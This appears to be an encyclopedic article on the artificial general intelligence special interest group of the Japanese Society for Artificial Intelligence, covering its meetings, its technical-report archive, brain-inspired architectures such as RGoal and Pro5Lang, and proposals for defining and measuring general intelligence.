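# The SIG-AGI meetings of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence and their technical reports

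## What are the SIG-AGI meetings, and how are their papers published?

SIG-AGI is the special interest group on artificial general intelligence of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI). Its Japanese name is Hanyo Jinko Chino Kenkyukai. The group began in 2015, meets about three times a year and held its 33rd meeting in August 2026. Speakers write technical reports to accompany their talks, and these are free to read on J-STAGE, the online publishing platform of the Japan Science and Technology Agency. The reports cover topics ranging from models of brain regions to AI safety and the legal status of AI systems.

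The group defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI with a range of application as broad as a human's and a strong ability to generalise. SIG-AGI (2015) used that wording to announce the group's founding, and SIG-AGI (2026) used nearly the same wording in the programme of the 32nd meeting. The definition sets no test or threshold. In 2015 the organisers wrote that people had long thought the goal out of reach, but that deep learning had made it worth investing in. By 2026 they wrote that research had sped up sharply in the 2020s and that the amount of practical work was growing.

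JSAI had 5,122 regular members and 956 student members at the end of March 2026, according to its report to the general meeting (JSAI, 2026). It runs 30 special interest groups, of which four are Type 1, 24 are Type 2 and two are Type 3. SIG-AGI is a Type 2 group. It also started as Type 2, according to JSAI's *2016年定時社員総会(第31回)* (2016), the report on fiscal 2015, but a year later JSAI's *2017年定時社員総会(第32回)* (2017) listed it as the only Type 3 group. The type matters to readers mainly because all Type 2 groups share one report series.

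### How the group began

According to Dentsu-ho, the online magazine of the advertising company Dentsu, the group's chair, Hiroshi Yamakawa, began promoting AGI in Japan after attending the fifth AGI conference at Oxford in 2012. Two years later, Yamakawa and Ryutaro Ichise of the National Institute of Informatics edited a special issue of JSAI's journal on AGI. The contents page, JSAI's *Artificial Intelligence Vol. 29 No. 3 (May. 2014)* (2014), lists a survey by Ben Goertzel, a leading AGI researcher, a Japanese translation of a twelve-author paper on the path to human-level AGI, and an introduction to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. Yamakawa and Ichise closed the issue with a report on AGI meetings already under way in Japan, so the meetings began before the official group existed. Four of the five people who ran SIG-AGI in 2026 had written or translated something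 for that issue.

The public launch was a free 105-minute symposium at the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo on 30 September 2015. Yamakawa opened it, and Goertzel, then head of the AGI Society, gave an hour-long keynote on whether an AGI needs a rich body and whether a robot or a virtual world suits the purpose better. Ichise then spoke for fifteen minutes on the state of AGI research, and a short discussion followed. The contents page of JSAI's journal, *Artificial Intelligence Vol. 31 No.1 (jan. 2016)* (2016), lists a report on the event.

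The first ordinary meeting followed on 16 December 2015 at the internet company Dwango, whose AI laboratory employed Yamakawa at the time. It had 12 talks and an audience of 80. The founders also held senior roles in the society. In fiscal 2016, Yamakawa was editor-in-chief of its journal and Ichise was the deputy.

### What happens at a meeting

The 32nd meeting, held on the afternoon of 19 March 2026, was fairly typical. People could attend at the Ookayama campus of the Institute of Science Tokyo or on Zoom. Attendance was free, but participants had to register by the day before.

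Roy Siegelmann, a postdoctoral researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the 45-minute invited talk over Zoom after five minutes of opening remarks. The talk covered language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text, and a tension in aligning them with human norms. People refuse to use models that have too little alignment, but models that have too much repeat whatever story prevails.

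Six regular talks filled the rest of the afternoon, four "long" (30 minutes) and two "short" (15 minutes). The long talks covered a dialogue system that detects gaps in its own knowledge, job-interview training with a language model, a model that generates language and action together, and a programming language for automatic program synthesis. In the short talks, researchers from the telecommunications company NTT discussed firing patterns in spiking neural networks, and Yoshinori Okamoto, a patent attorney, discussed the certification of AGI. The meeting closed at 16:50, and the papers were due to appear on J-STAGE the same day. JSAI forbids unauthorised recording and may bar offenders from its later events, so the papers are the main public record of the talks.

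One meeting drew only 34 people. The audience is far larger when SIG-AGI meets at JSAI's joint SIG conference, a yearly event where many of the society's groups hold parallel sessions. SIG-AGI drew 140 people there in December 2024 (JSAI, 2025) and 177 in December 2025, the largest audience of any group in both years. The subject evidently attracts researchers who would not make a separate trip for it, though a stand-alone meeting in August 2024 also drew 106.

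The schedule also changes when SIG-AGI meets as part of the joint conference. In February 2021 the conference took place online, and SIG-AGI (2021) divided its programme into morning and late-afternoon sessions. In the morning, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, spoke for an hour on risk analysis and AGI, and two Japanese researchers, Hiroshi Nakagawa and Satoshi Kurihara, joined a half-hour question session. Four regular talks followed in the late afternoon. In November 2023, nine talks ran from half past ten until nearly half past five, with a long midday break for an industry session, according to the programme of JSAI's *合同研究会2023* (2022).

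The group occasionally uses other formats. It called for papers for a session on AGI and its effects on society at JSAI's annual conference in May 2017 (JSAI, 2016). It also held a workshop in 2022 and a panel in 2025, each on a single theme.

The group's leadership has changed little. Yamakawa is listed as chair in its programmes for 2015, 2021 and 2026, first from Dwango and later from the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a non-profit that aims to build AGI from machine learning modules arranged like the regions of the brain. Ichise was lead manager, the second-highest post, in 2015 and still in 2021. By March 2026, Rafal Rzepka of Hokkaido University, previously an ordinary manager, had taken over that post. The other managers in 2026 were Naoya Arakawa, also of the Initiative, Satoru Shimada of the drone company Aerosense, and Kotaro Funakoshi of the Institute of Science Tokyo. An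 account of the 2025 panel calls Rzepka "chairperson". This probably means chair of the panel, since Yamakawa is listed as chair in the group's own records.

### How to read the archive

J-STAGE hosts the papers in a series titled *JSAI Technical Report, Type 2 SIG* in English. Readers need no login, and under JSAI's terms for the series, the authors in principle keep the copyright. Each group's issues have their own prefix, which is AGI for this group.

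A paper number gives the group, the meeting and the position in the programme. SIG-AGI-018-04 is therefore the fourth paper of the 18th meeting, in this case Ichisugi's *Research plan of brain-based AGI architecture based on the reward maximization principle*. Invited talks count too: Siegelmann's was SIG-AGI-032-01. On J-STAGE the same information is scattered over several fields, some of them misleading:

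- **Page.** This field often gives the order of the paper. *A Study of Evaluation Method for Cognitive Architectures* (2015) has the page entry "12-" because it was the twelfth paper of the first meeting. Some later issues have true page ranges.
- **Volume.** This is usually the calendar year, but JSAI's *The 26th SIG-AGI* (2024), an issue dated 8 March 2024, sits in volume 2023. Japan's fiscal year, which ends in March, would explain that, except that JSAI's *The 20th SIG-AGI* (2022), also a March issue, sits in volume 2022.
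- **Publication date.** It can differ from the day of the meeting. The second meeting took place on 28 March 2016, while its papers bear the date of 27 March.
- **Release date.** The papers of the second and third meetings reached J-STAGE only on 16 September 2021, five years late. Recent issues appear on the day of the meeting or close to it.

The archive is also incomplete. JSAI counted six talks at the second meeting, two of them invited, but JSAI's *The 2nd SIG-AGI* (2016) contains only two papers, numbered 01 and 04. Counting only papers therefore understates the group's activity in its early years. The table gives the number of papers on J-STAGE and the attendance from JSAI's annual reports for meetings across the whole period.

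| Meeting | Date | Papers on J-STAGE | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 16 December 2015 | 12 | 80 |
| 2nd | 28 March 2016 | 2 | 90 |
| 3rd | 12 September 2016 | 5 | 20 |
| 20th | 15 March 2022 | 4 | – |
| 26th | 8 March 2024 | 11 | – |
| 27th | 8 August 2024 | 6 | 106 |
| 29th | 17 March 2025 | 7 | 48 |
| 31st | 1 December 2025 | 10 | 177 |
| 33rd | 21 August 2026 | 8 | – |

The first meeting had more papers than any later one in the table, and interest in AGI over the following decade did not lead to longer programmes. In early September 2026, the latest issue in the archive was from the 33rd meeting. A 34th would fall in the year-end slot that the group gave to the joint conference in 2024 and 2025.

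### Who checks the papers

J-STAGE classes every item in the series as a research or technical report. JSAI's notice on the archive covers access and copyright but not refereeing. Papers are also often released on the day of the talk, with no visible stage for revising them in response to a referee. It is safest to read a SIG-AGI paper as a working paper that only its author vouches for.

The meetings are certainly open to a wide range of contributors. The nine talks in November 2023 came from university researchers in Tokyo, Osaka and Hokkaido, staff of research institutes, a technology company and a law firm, and an independent author, Hideto Ishihara. Ishihara's papers are the clearest example of this openness. One of them fills 220 of the 257 pages of JSAI's *The 27th SIG-AGI* (2024). In its two-sentence abstract, he proposes to discuss a theory of English learning for entrance examinations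 and perhaps "world models". His next paper, in JSAI's *The 29th SIG-AGI* (2025), concerns a "peace-oriented property". Another, in JSAI's *The 31st SIG-AGI* (2025), combines a "Θ(1)-robot", a "kami concept" and a conjecture from harmonic analysis. Both 2025 abstracts end with a statement that readers may take the contents as rigorous mathematical formulas, but neither includes a result that anyone could check.

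Ishihara also has a paper, without an abstract, in JSAI's *第33回汎用人工知能研究会* (August 2026). The paper directly before it, by Takahara, Okada and Ijuin, reports a careful experiment on code review by language models. They made 30 test items by turning real bug fixes from four open-source projects back into bugs, and ran 12 models on them in four set-ups. One project was newer than the models' training data, to guard against models that had already seen the answers. They tested whether elaborate reviewing schemes find more defects than other ways of spending the same money, and pooling several runs of one model came out best for 8 of the 12 models. The archive's labels don't indicate that these two papers differ in kind.

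Still, because the group accepts unfinished work, outsiders can follow a project from its first sketch. Ichisugi's paper at the 18th meeting was a research plan, which refereed venues seldom print. In March 2022 Ichisugi and colleagues introduced Pro5Lang, a language meant for programs that an AGI would write for itself, when they had tried it on only a few test programs. Four years later the team presented a version in Python. The drawback of this openness seems tolerable for readers who know the field, since they can skip papers without substance, but it misleads readers who take a paper's place on J-STAGE, next to refereed journals, as a mark of approval.

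Every year a committee examines the papers from all of JSAI's special interest groups, and the society's board then confirms the winners of the SIG excellence award. Tawatsuji and Matsui won an award in fiscal 2016 for a model of brain function meant to explain why the facial expressions of a humanlike agent can provoke negative feelings. SIG-AGI had no paper among the 20 winners of fiscal 2024. For fiscal 2025 the society's report lists SIG-AGI-032-05 among 24 papers chosen from 521, in the same form that earlier reports used for the excellence award.

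That paper, by Kawakami, Funakoshi and colleagues at the Institute of Science Tokyo, presents a generative model that produces language and action simultaneously, as two time series. SIG-AGI had 21 regular talks that year, so its one award almost exactly matches the society's average of about one per 22 talks. However, the 24 winners came from 17 different groups, which suggests that the committee likes to spread the awards around. The award is therefore better evidence of that paper's quality than of the standard of the series.

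## What designs for general intelligence have the papers proposed?

Most of the designs in the series are based on the human brain, but they follow it at different levels of detail. Some researchers want to rebuild the brain region by region. Others try to reproduce only what they believe a region computes, and a few start from an existing psychological model of the mind.

### The whole brain architecture

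The whole brain architecture is based on the idea that general intelligence comes from many specialised brain regions working together. If so, separate teams could each write the machine learning module for one region, but they would need software to run the modules together and a specification of each region's inputs and outputs. The series has one paper on the software and another on the specification.

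At the first meeting in 2015, a developer presented BriCA (Brain-inspired Computing Architecture), software for connecting and running any number of machine learning modules. The talk covered its requirements, concepts and progress, and the work remaining on its core features. The project counted on a community of developers to help build the architecture.

The specification, presented in 2018, concerned the entorhinal cortex, through which information reaches the hippocampus, a region central to memory. The researchers considered a machine learning version of the hippocampal circuit indispensable, but too complex to attempt directly. They therefore defined the entorhinal cortex's inputs and outputs, what these signals mean and what the region does with them. They used this framework to judge existing theories, and it could also be used to judge future models. They had not yet built the planned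 model of the hippocampus itself.

Tawatsuji, Nakamura and Matsui described a related obstacle in JSAI's *第13回汎用人工知能研究会* (2019). They wrote that brain-based architectures are so individual that researchers seldom refer to models built on someone else's architecture. The three proposed a common way of describing groups of neurons as devices that turn one kind of information into another, starting with the circuit for rapid eye movements.

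### RGoal and the ladder

Yuuji Ichisugi and colleagues, most of them at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), chose a faster route to demonstrating the essential parts of a brain-like AGI, and regarded the region-by-region work as complementary. Their technical programme is the longest in the series. Ichisugi worked on programming languages and parallel processing before turning to the brain in 2005, according to *強化学習で行動・推論・対話の制御プログラムを獲得する脳型AGIアーキテクチャの設計* (Ichisugi, Takahashi and colleagues, 2025). That background shows in the programme's central idea that the prefrontal cortex, which handles planning and reasoning, writes programs by trial and error.

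The core of the programme is RGoal, which Ichisugi, Takahashi and colleagues introduced in *The RGoal Architecture* in August 2018. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from experience which actions bring the most total reward. An RGoal agent can take an ordinary action or call a subroutine, a learned way of reaching a particular state, called the subgoal. Subroutines can call one another without limit. The agent keeps its unfinished subgoals in a stack and returns to the previous one when it reaches the current one. It also learns which subroutine can call which, something the designer decided in earlier systems.

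The agent receives a fixed penalty for each step and no separate reward for reaching a subgoal, so it learns to reach each subgoal in as few steps as possible. Ichisugi (2021), in *報酬最大化原理にもとづく脳型ＡＧＩアーキテクチャの構想*, counts this as an advantage because nobody has to decide how much reward to give for a half-finished task.

Ichisugi gives the example of a ladder. Fetching an object from a high shelf, changing a light bulb and cutting a branch are different tasks, but all begin with "place the ladder". Suppose each step counts as 1, calling a subroutine also counts as 1, and placing the ladder takes 6 steps. The numbers in this table are invented.

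| Task | Call | Place the ladder | Finish the task | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the object | 1 | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| Change the bulb | 1 | 6 | 4 | 11 |
| Cut the branch | 1 | 6 | 5 | 12 |

An agent that learned each task separately would learn routes of 9, 10 and 11 steps, or 30 steps in all. An RGoal agent learns the 6 steps for placing the ladder once and then the three endings, or 18 steps in all. If the ladder is in a store room, "place the ladder" can itself call "go to the store room".

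The mathematics behind this is a split of the expected reward into two parts:

Q_G((s, g), a) = Q(s, g, a) + V_G(g)

Here, s is the current state, g the subgoal, a the next action and G the final goal. The first term is the expected reward until the agent reaches the subgoal, which is −6 at the start of the ladder routine. The second is the expected reward from there to the final goal, which is −3, −4 or −5 depending on the task. Since G does not appear in the first term, the agent can use the same stored value for all three tasks.

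Ichisugi, Takahashi and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Unlimited Recursive Subroutine Calls*, tested RGoal in a grid maze. They marked 20 places as landmarks, which served as starting points, goals and possible subgoals. The agent learned faster when it could nest subroutines more deeply. However, it learned slightly more slowly with a limit of 100 levels than with a limit of four, so the experiment gave no evidence that unlimited depth is useful. The best final score came from an agent without subroutines, because subroutines can lead the agent into detours: if a low branch were 8 steps away without the ladder, an agent in the habit of fetching the ladder would still take 12. The team found that an agent could unlearn the detours if it explored widely at first and became more selective later.

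Their most striking result came from what they call thought-mode, in which the agent simulates the task before moving, jumping from landmark to landmark and using the learned costs as its model of the world. The team first trained the agent for two million steps on short trips only, which made up 60 of the 380 possible pairs of start and goal. With enough simulated runs, it then found approximate routes for unfamiliar long trips almost immediately. The agent had generalised beyond its training, though in a small world and with landmarks that the researchers had chosen.

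*Recursive Reinforcement Learning*, a paper published elsewhere, gives the general idea some theoretical support. It covers decision problems that can call one another and includes a proof that a learning algorithm for them converges when they are finite and each has a single exit. An RGoal subroutine also has a single exit, but the proof is for a different algorithm.

### From subroutines to a programming language

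RGoal stores a value for every combination of state, subgoal and action in a table that soon becomes enormous. In *A Preliminary Study of a Table Compression Method Using a Unification Mechanism* (2018), Ichisugi, Takahashi and colleagues proposed replacing the table's entries with patterns that contain variables. They tried this in a world with one hand, two blocks and three positions. A single rule for moving a held block covered 12 situations, and the programs for two tasks each worked in all 108 combinations of shapes and positions. The researchers wrote the rules themselves and checked that they ran, hoping that an agent would eventually learn them on its own.

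The team still learned from the exercise that RGoal needed a stack, which the first version lacked. Without one, the agent has to learn how to continue after each subroutine separately for each final goal, which defeats the purpose of sharing subroutines. The compression also loses detail, because a rule for moving a block any distance can store only the average cost.

A year later the team turned from moving blocks to reasoning. In *Preliminary study of theorem proving with RGoal hierarchical reinforcement learning architecture*, Ichisugi, Takahashi and colleagues treated a statement to prove as a subgoal and the statements it depends on as further subgoals. They tested the program on a child's inference about whether there was anything left to eat at home. There had been snacks and chocolate the day before, and the child's brother had not eaten the chocolate. The program considered the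 snacks first, found no evidence that any were left, started again from the beginning and concluded that the chocolate was left. Here too the researchers supplied every rule, and the program did not learn which rules to prefer.

In JSAI's *The 14th SIG-AGI* (2020), the team proposed that an agent could learn by itself which rules of inference to use if it judged them by efficiency instead of correctness. RGoal learns how efficiently each rule leads to the right answer, and the agent comes to prefer the efficient ones. A rule that keeps causing problems loses value, and the agent stops using it. This ties logic to experience, which has always been hard to do in symbolic AI. However, such a system only approximates logic, and the team accepts that it may be incomplete or even contradict itself.

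SIG-AGI-018-04, the 2021 research plan, combined these pieces. Ichisugi divided the agent into a module that determines what counts as reward and another that learns how to obtain it, so that an engineer could give a machine a new purpose by redesigning only the first. The learning module's working memory is a generative model, a statistical model of how the state of the world produces sensor readings. Because this memory can hold only states that are possible in the world, the agent has fewer programs to search through.

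Ichisugi also argued, unusually, that machines fall short of AGI because they are not specialised enough for the tasks humans face, and that computing power alone cannot make up for this. The first AGI people need, on this view, is one that can do a job about as well as a person once taught. The plan was therefore to start with agents whose rules the researchers wrote, then have agents learn from one another through conversation and imitation, and finally have them pass that knowledge on.

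A prototype for the first stage had to crack a shell with a stone and eat the nut inside. The first version needed dozens of rules, mostly about coordinates. The second needed six, because the team dropped exact distances and built more of the work into the basic actions. The shorter program is easier to learn, but only because the designers had already solved part of the problem.

In *Episodic Memory Mechanisms of Pro5Lang, a Target Language for Program Synthesis* (2022), Ichisugi, Nakada and colleagues gave a large memory to Pro5Lang, the language in which the synthesized programs are written. A rule in Pro5Lang specifies a state, a subgoal and an action. The action can call a subroutine, write a statement into a register (a small short-term store) or recall a statement from memory. The memory accepts only statements that the program has proved, including what the agent has perceived. So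 if all the rules and the starting knowledge are correct, everything in memory is true, even after the agent forgets some of it.

One small test program inferred that Socrates is mortal, and another repeated the chocolate example. The team wrote the rules and starting knowledge by hand, and this version could not yet act on an environment. The paper also describes a problem the team had not solved. If an agent holds both the correct belief that Paris is the capital of France and the false belief that London is, a question about the capital matches both memories equally well. Lowering the value of the rule that generates the question does not remove the error.

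In March 2024, Ichisugi, Nakada and colleagues returned to learning in *Improvements to the Monte Carlo version of RGoal algorithm*. When several tasks share a subroutine, each task can shift the subroutine's stored values in a different direction. To keep learning stable, they changed the reference point from which the agent measures those values. The new version worked on several test tasks.

*複雑な知能を生み出す極限まで簡素化された環境の設計*, by Ichisugi, Takahashi and colleagues (December 2024), describes a world of rooms and objects without distances or coordinates. The team left these out because they wanted to study planning and reasoning, while other parts of the brain handle space and skilled movement. In the test task, an agent called Alice must collect a key from one room, take it to a box in another and open the box to get gold. Two rules form the main program, and seven more handle finding two things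 and bringing them together. The team hopes a society of such agents will one day develop its own laws and economy, but at the time the agents could not observe or talk to each other.

The Python version of March 2026 had the more practical aim of making Pro5Lang easier for other researchers to try, because the original was embedded in the programming language Java. In *プログラム合成対象言語Pro5LangのPython実装と構文の検討*, Nakada, Ichisugi and colleagues rewrote the language, proposed a cleaner notation and planned to publish the code on GitHub. Their worked example starts from four facts about who is whose parent and uses seven rules to find an uncle and his nephew. As written, the rules do not require two siblings to be different people, so an unlucky recall could make a man the uncle of his own child. The example is only a demonstration, but it shows that the promise of a memory free of falsehoods depends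 heavily on the rules.

### Motivation, consciousness and small agents

Other researchers in the series built on ACT-R, a cognitive architecture that psychologists use to model human thought. In 2018 one group connected ACT-R to a three-dimensional game engine, so that ACT-R made an agent's decisions and the engine moved its body. A communication server linked the two and kept them independent, so a designer could change the agent's behaviour by swapping the ACT-R model or adjusting its parameters.

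A year later, Nagashima, Morita and Takeuchi asked what could motivate an agent that nobody rewards. ACT-R works by matching patterns and can compile past matches into new rules. They proposed treating the discovery of a pattern as a reward in itself, which would give the agent a form of curiosity. RGoal has nothing comparable, since its agent pursues a goal that someone has set.

At the same meeting in November 2019, Ryota Kanai and colleagues proposed, more speculatively, that consciousness evolved as a platform for general intelligence. They defined general intelligence as the ability to solve new problems with knowledge and models from past experience. They thought an agent could do this by simulating a solution, combining models it already has or generating new ones, and they matched each method to a theory of consciousness. In their account, consciousness brings specialised models together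 so that the agent can combine them freely, while subjective qualities such as the redness of red help the agent choose which model to use.

The hypothesis is useful because it gives engineers functions to build. But the fact that these functions help with new problems is weak evidence that consciousness evolved to provide them, because a machine might perform all of them without any experience. At that meeting, Satoshi Hikida was more cautious, treating consciousness and generality as separate matters, but thought it worth borrowing some functions of consciousness to make AI perform better.

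In 2022, Naoya Arakawa listed abilities that AI still lacked. Between 2023 and 2025, Arakawa built small working agents, inspired by the brain, for matching, eye movement, parsing and word learning. The eye-movement agent, described in the March 2024 issue, looks at shapes on a screen and controls a cursor. Like a person, it has central and peripheral vision.

The parser in the March 2025 issue from JSAI finds the structure of a sentence without a grammar. It joins word types that often occur side by side, such as an article and a noun, and labels the pair with the type of word that would fit between its neighbours. It can then join that pair to something else. In experiments with an artificial grammar, this was enough for primitive parsing. Each of these agents does one thing, and the whole brain architecture was meant to solve the problem of combining them.

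### Toy scale and the rise of language models

All this work can be criticised for staying at toy scale while language models advanced. Ichisugi's programme ran for almost eight years and went from a maze with 20 landmarks to a family with four recorded parent-child links. In May 2025 Ichisugi and colleagues reported that they had confirmed the individual parts at a minimal level but had not yet demonstrated the whole architecture.

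Ichisugi wants to build a society of agents, but other researchers had already built a simulated town of agents on ChatGPT in 2023. They gave one agent the wish to hold a Valentine's party, and the party took place a few days later. In a talk in December 2024, Ichisugi described this project and pointed out that people had supplied the motive. Ichisugi also quoted the developers of a similar project, who admitted that their agents struggled with spatial reasoning and lacked human drives such as survival and curiosity.

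In the same talk, Ichisugi and colleagues answered the objection by arguing that language models mainly match patterns and reason badly in mathematics. Irrelevant details in a question made even OpenAI's o1-preview less accurate. The models also invent facts, and users can trick them into breaking their rules, because the models have not learned exactly what is true or what is wrong. The speakers argued that more parameters and data would not help, since scaling had already reached its limits, and that more time to think would not help either, because a longer chain of inaccurate steps is useless.

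The claim about mathematics was reasonable in 2024 but became untenable in 2026, when AI systems proved conjectures that had long been open. Those results also weaken the claim about thinking time, since a computer checked some of the long proofs step by step. The claim that scaling had reached its limits also looks wrong, given how far the models have advanced since. But many others had doubts similar to Ichisugi's. In a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which the 2025 talk cites, 76% of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI.

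Only the reply's points about how language models are built still hold. A model keeps its working state largely as text, which is ambiguous and cannot directly hold a sensory image. Its skills are in its parameters and its current information is in the text, so it cannot easily turn what it has just read into a lasting skill. In Pro5Lang, rules and facts have the same format, and an agent could in principle add new rules or facts one at a time. Language models' success in mathematics does not refute these points, but it makes them less likely to prevent human-level ability. Ichisugi had only asked whether they would.

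The complaint about invented facts also still applies, because a proof checker cannot establish what happened yesterday. But Pro5Lang has a similar problem, as the example of the two capitals of France shows. The team argues that its restricted memory makes programs easier to learn than in a more permissive language. A convincing test would be whether an agent can work out the key-and-box program from its own experience, instead of receiving the rules from its designers. Ichisugi planned to retire at the end of March 2026, so that test probably depends on whether other researchers take up the Python version.

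## How have the papers defined and tested general intelligence?

Testing a design for general intelligence requires a definition that specifies what to measure. SIG-AGI's definition refers to a human-like range of application, but doesn't specify how to measure it. A year before the group began, three people who later ran it suggested a slightly more concrete definition. *Actuality in the field of artificial general intelligence* (Arakawa, Yamakawa and Ichise, 2014) calls an AI general if its designers built it to acquire many kinds of skill and not to do one particular task. This definition depends on what a system can learn, which is harder to test than what it can already do.

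### Human abilities as a yardstick

Ichise made the first concrete proposal at the first meeting in 2015. Researchers had developed many cognitive architectures but had no standard way to compare them, so *A Study of Evaluation Method for Cognitive Architectures* suggested using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, a catalogue of human mental abilities. Psychologists built the model by giving people many different tests and looking at which scores rise and fall together. It has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning, acquired knowledge and short-term memory below that, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

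The CHC model describes how people differ but does not specify how a machine should work. In *Comparison Between Cognitive Architectures Based On CHC Model*, Ichise therefore began to recast it in terms of data and processing, because an architecture uses stored experience to turn a stimulus into a response. The aim was to derive criteria for evaluating designs.

An early objection was that such a measure is centred on humans, since it presumes an AI that behaves like a person. A machine may also have one ability without the others that accompany it in people. A pocket calculator, for example, is excellent at arithmetic and can do nothing else. No fixed set of tasks can distinguish a general system from a bundle of specialised programs with a switch that selects the right one.

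In 2025, researchers elsewhere still used the CHC model to score language models against a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Their most serious gap was in storing long-term memories.

### A sum over all possible worlds

Two tutorials on 14 September 2017 presented a theory of intelligence that does not refer to humans. According to the abstracts in JSAI's *第6回汎用人工知能研究会* (2017), Miyabe introduced Solomonoff induction, a general method of prediction, and Aizawa introduced AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent based on that method.

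Solomonoff induction makes predictions using every computer program that could have produced the data seen so far. Each program gets a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. Suppose only two programs reproduce the sequence 010101. One is 10 bits long and continues with 0, while the other is 13 bits long and continues with 1. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so the probability that the next digit is 0 is 8/9.

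AIXI treats the whole world as such a program. It weighs all the programs that fit its experience and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter turned the same idea into a measure of intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent and E is the set of all computable environments, scaled so that the total reward in each is at most 1. V(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates that environment, so simple environments count for more. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction.

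Under this weighting, a specialist can outscore a generalist if its speciality is simple enough. Suppose only three environments exist, with shortest programs of 3, 5 and 10 bits. An agent that earns half the possible reward in each scores about 0.08, while one that earns all of the reward in the simplest and none in the others scores 0.125.

Nobody can compute the measure, because no program can calculate K for every environment. If one could, a short program could use it to find and generate the first environment with a K of more than a million bits. That is a contradiction, because a K that high means no short program can generate the environment. The sum also has infinitely many terms, and the weights depend on the choice of programming language. The measure is still useful in theory, and a 2025 result on power-seeking again involved universal AI. To test real machines, researchers had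 to use more modest methods.

### A robot that cannot speak, and other milestones

At the same meeting in 2017, Osawa and colleagues suggested that AGI researchers should aim for Minidora, a small robot from the anime *Doraemon*. Minidora cannot speak a human language, but the group assumed that it shares people's model of the mind. They considered its need for human help an advantage, because a character with limited abilities is technically within reach and a robot that people have to assist has social value. A second paper reported on the hardware for a small robot that communicates by moving its arms, changing its expression and driving around.

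In a third paper, Kiyomaru, Osawa and Imai tested whether such a robot could take part in a conversation by having it play shiritori, a Japanese game in which each word must begin with the last sound of the previous one. The rule leaves few possible answers, and players tend to give typical ones, so a person can often guess the word from an unclear utterance. The team gave the robot the vocabulary of a kindergarten child and recorded expressive sounds with voice actors. The results suggested that people can play the game with a partner that does not speak. However, the human player supplies much of the intelligence in this experiment, and the proposal has no criterion for deciding when a robot has become a Minidora.

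Satoshi Hikida's experiment, presented at that meeting, tested generalisation more directly. Earlier researchers had trained an agent to play *Super Mario Bros.* with curiosity as its only reward, ignoring the game's points, and found that its skills carried over to a new stage. They had used only two stages. Hikida tested more and confirmed the result, though all the stages were from the same game.

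The Animal-AI Olympics of 2019 was a broader test. Software agents looked for food in a simulated arena, in tasks adapted from experiments on animals. The organisers kept the test tasks secret, which partly addressed the problem of the bundle of specialised programs, because entrants could not prepare a program for each task in advance. Arakawa and Yanome described the contest while it was under way, in JSAI's *The 12th SIG-AGI* (2019), and discussed its relevance to AGI and their own experience with the tasks.

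José Hernández-Orallo of the Polytechnic University of Valencia gave the invited talk on measurement at the 19th meeting, held online on 26 November 2021. According to the abstract from SIG-AGI (2021), he argued for measuring capabilities instead of performance on tasks. This requires working out what makes a task difficult, then finding the highest difficulty at which a system still succeeds. A score of 80% means little if most of the questions were easy. He also called for varying the test items systematically to check that success on one version carries over to another.

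### The workshop before ChatGPT

On 22 November 2022, eight days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, SIG-AGI held a workshop on a "third wave" of AGI research. *Remaining Issues with AGI as of 2022* (Arakawa, 2022) listed six things that AI could not yet do.

| Ability | What was missing in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Discovering a rule from one or a few examples, as in a matrix puzzle |
| Generative rules | Using a finite set of rules that produces infinitely many patterns |
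| The real world | Coping with unfamiliar places, such as making coffee in a strange kitchen |
| Social intelligence | Inferring what other people intend and believe |
| Language acquisition | Learning a language from rules and lived experience, as infants do |
| Mathematics | Even reliable addition |

*Remaining Issues with AGI as of 2022* attributes the issues to two causes. One is a lack of experience, since developers train AI on text and images from the internet and have little data from agents that act in the world. The other is that current AI is what Arakawa called "case-based", meaning that it solves problems by generalising from many examples. No finite set of examples can cover the infinitely many cases that a grammar or a system of arithmetic generates. Older symbolic programs handled such rules well, so Arakawa recommended combining the two approaches.

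The other speakers also expected large models to fall short. Ichisugi, whose brain-based architecture learns to write programs, argued on the panel that scaling up the deep learning models of the time would not produce human-like intelligence. GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were beginning to do what much of the cortex does, such as calling up an image from words. But they had no counterpart to the prefrontal cortex or the anterior cingulate cortex, which deals with emotion and motivation. Ichisugi thought both regions depend on reinforcement learning.

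Rzepka (2022), in *Large Language Models*, took the milder view that these models might only partially advance progress toward AGI. *SIG-AGI 2022 Panel on The Third Wave of AGI Research* reports that Rzepka discussed the good and bad sides of using them on the panel. Judging by the title, Kurihara (2022) seems to have been more hopeful in *How will large-scale AI models accelerate the realization of general-purpose AI?*

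Ichisugi was right that predicting text was not enough, as AI companies have since used reinforcement learning to train language models to work through problems step by step. But they did not need a model of the prefrontal cortex to do it.

### Arakawa's list in 2026

The list is most outdated on mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Understanding AI (November 2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that he found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026) certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Michael Rubinstein (November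 2026) confirmed the result with separate computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

Lean is also a system of generative rules, so the proof counts against that item as well. The argument from principle had a gap, because a network can learn the rule behind a finite set of examples even though the set cannot contain every case. Arakawa's recommendation looks better than the diagnosis, since pairing a learned model with a symbolic checker is close to the combination the paper called for.

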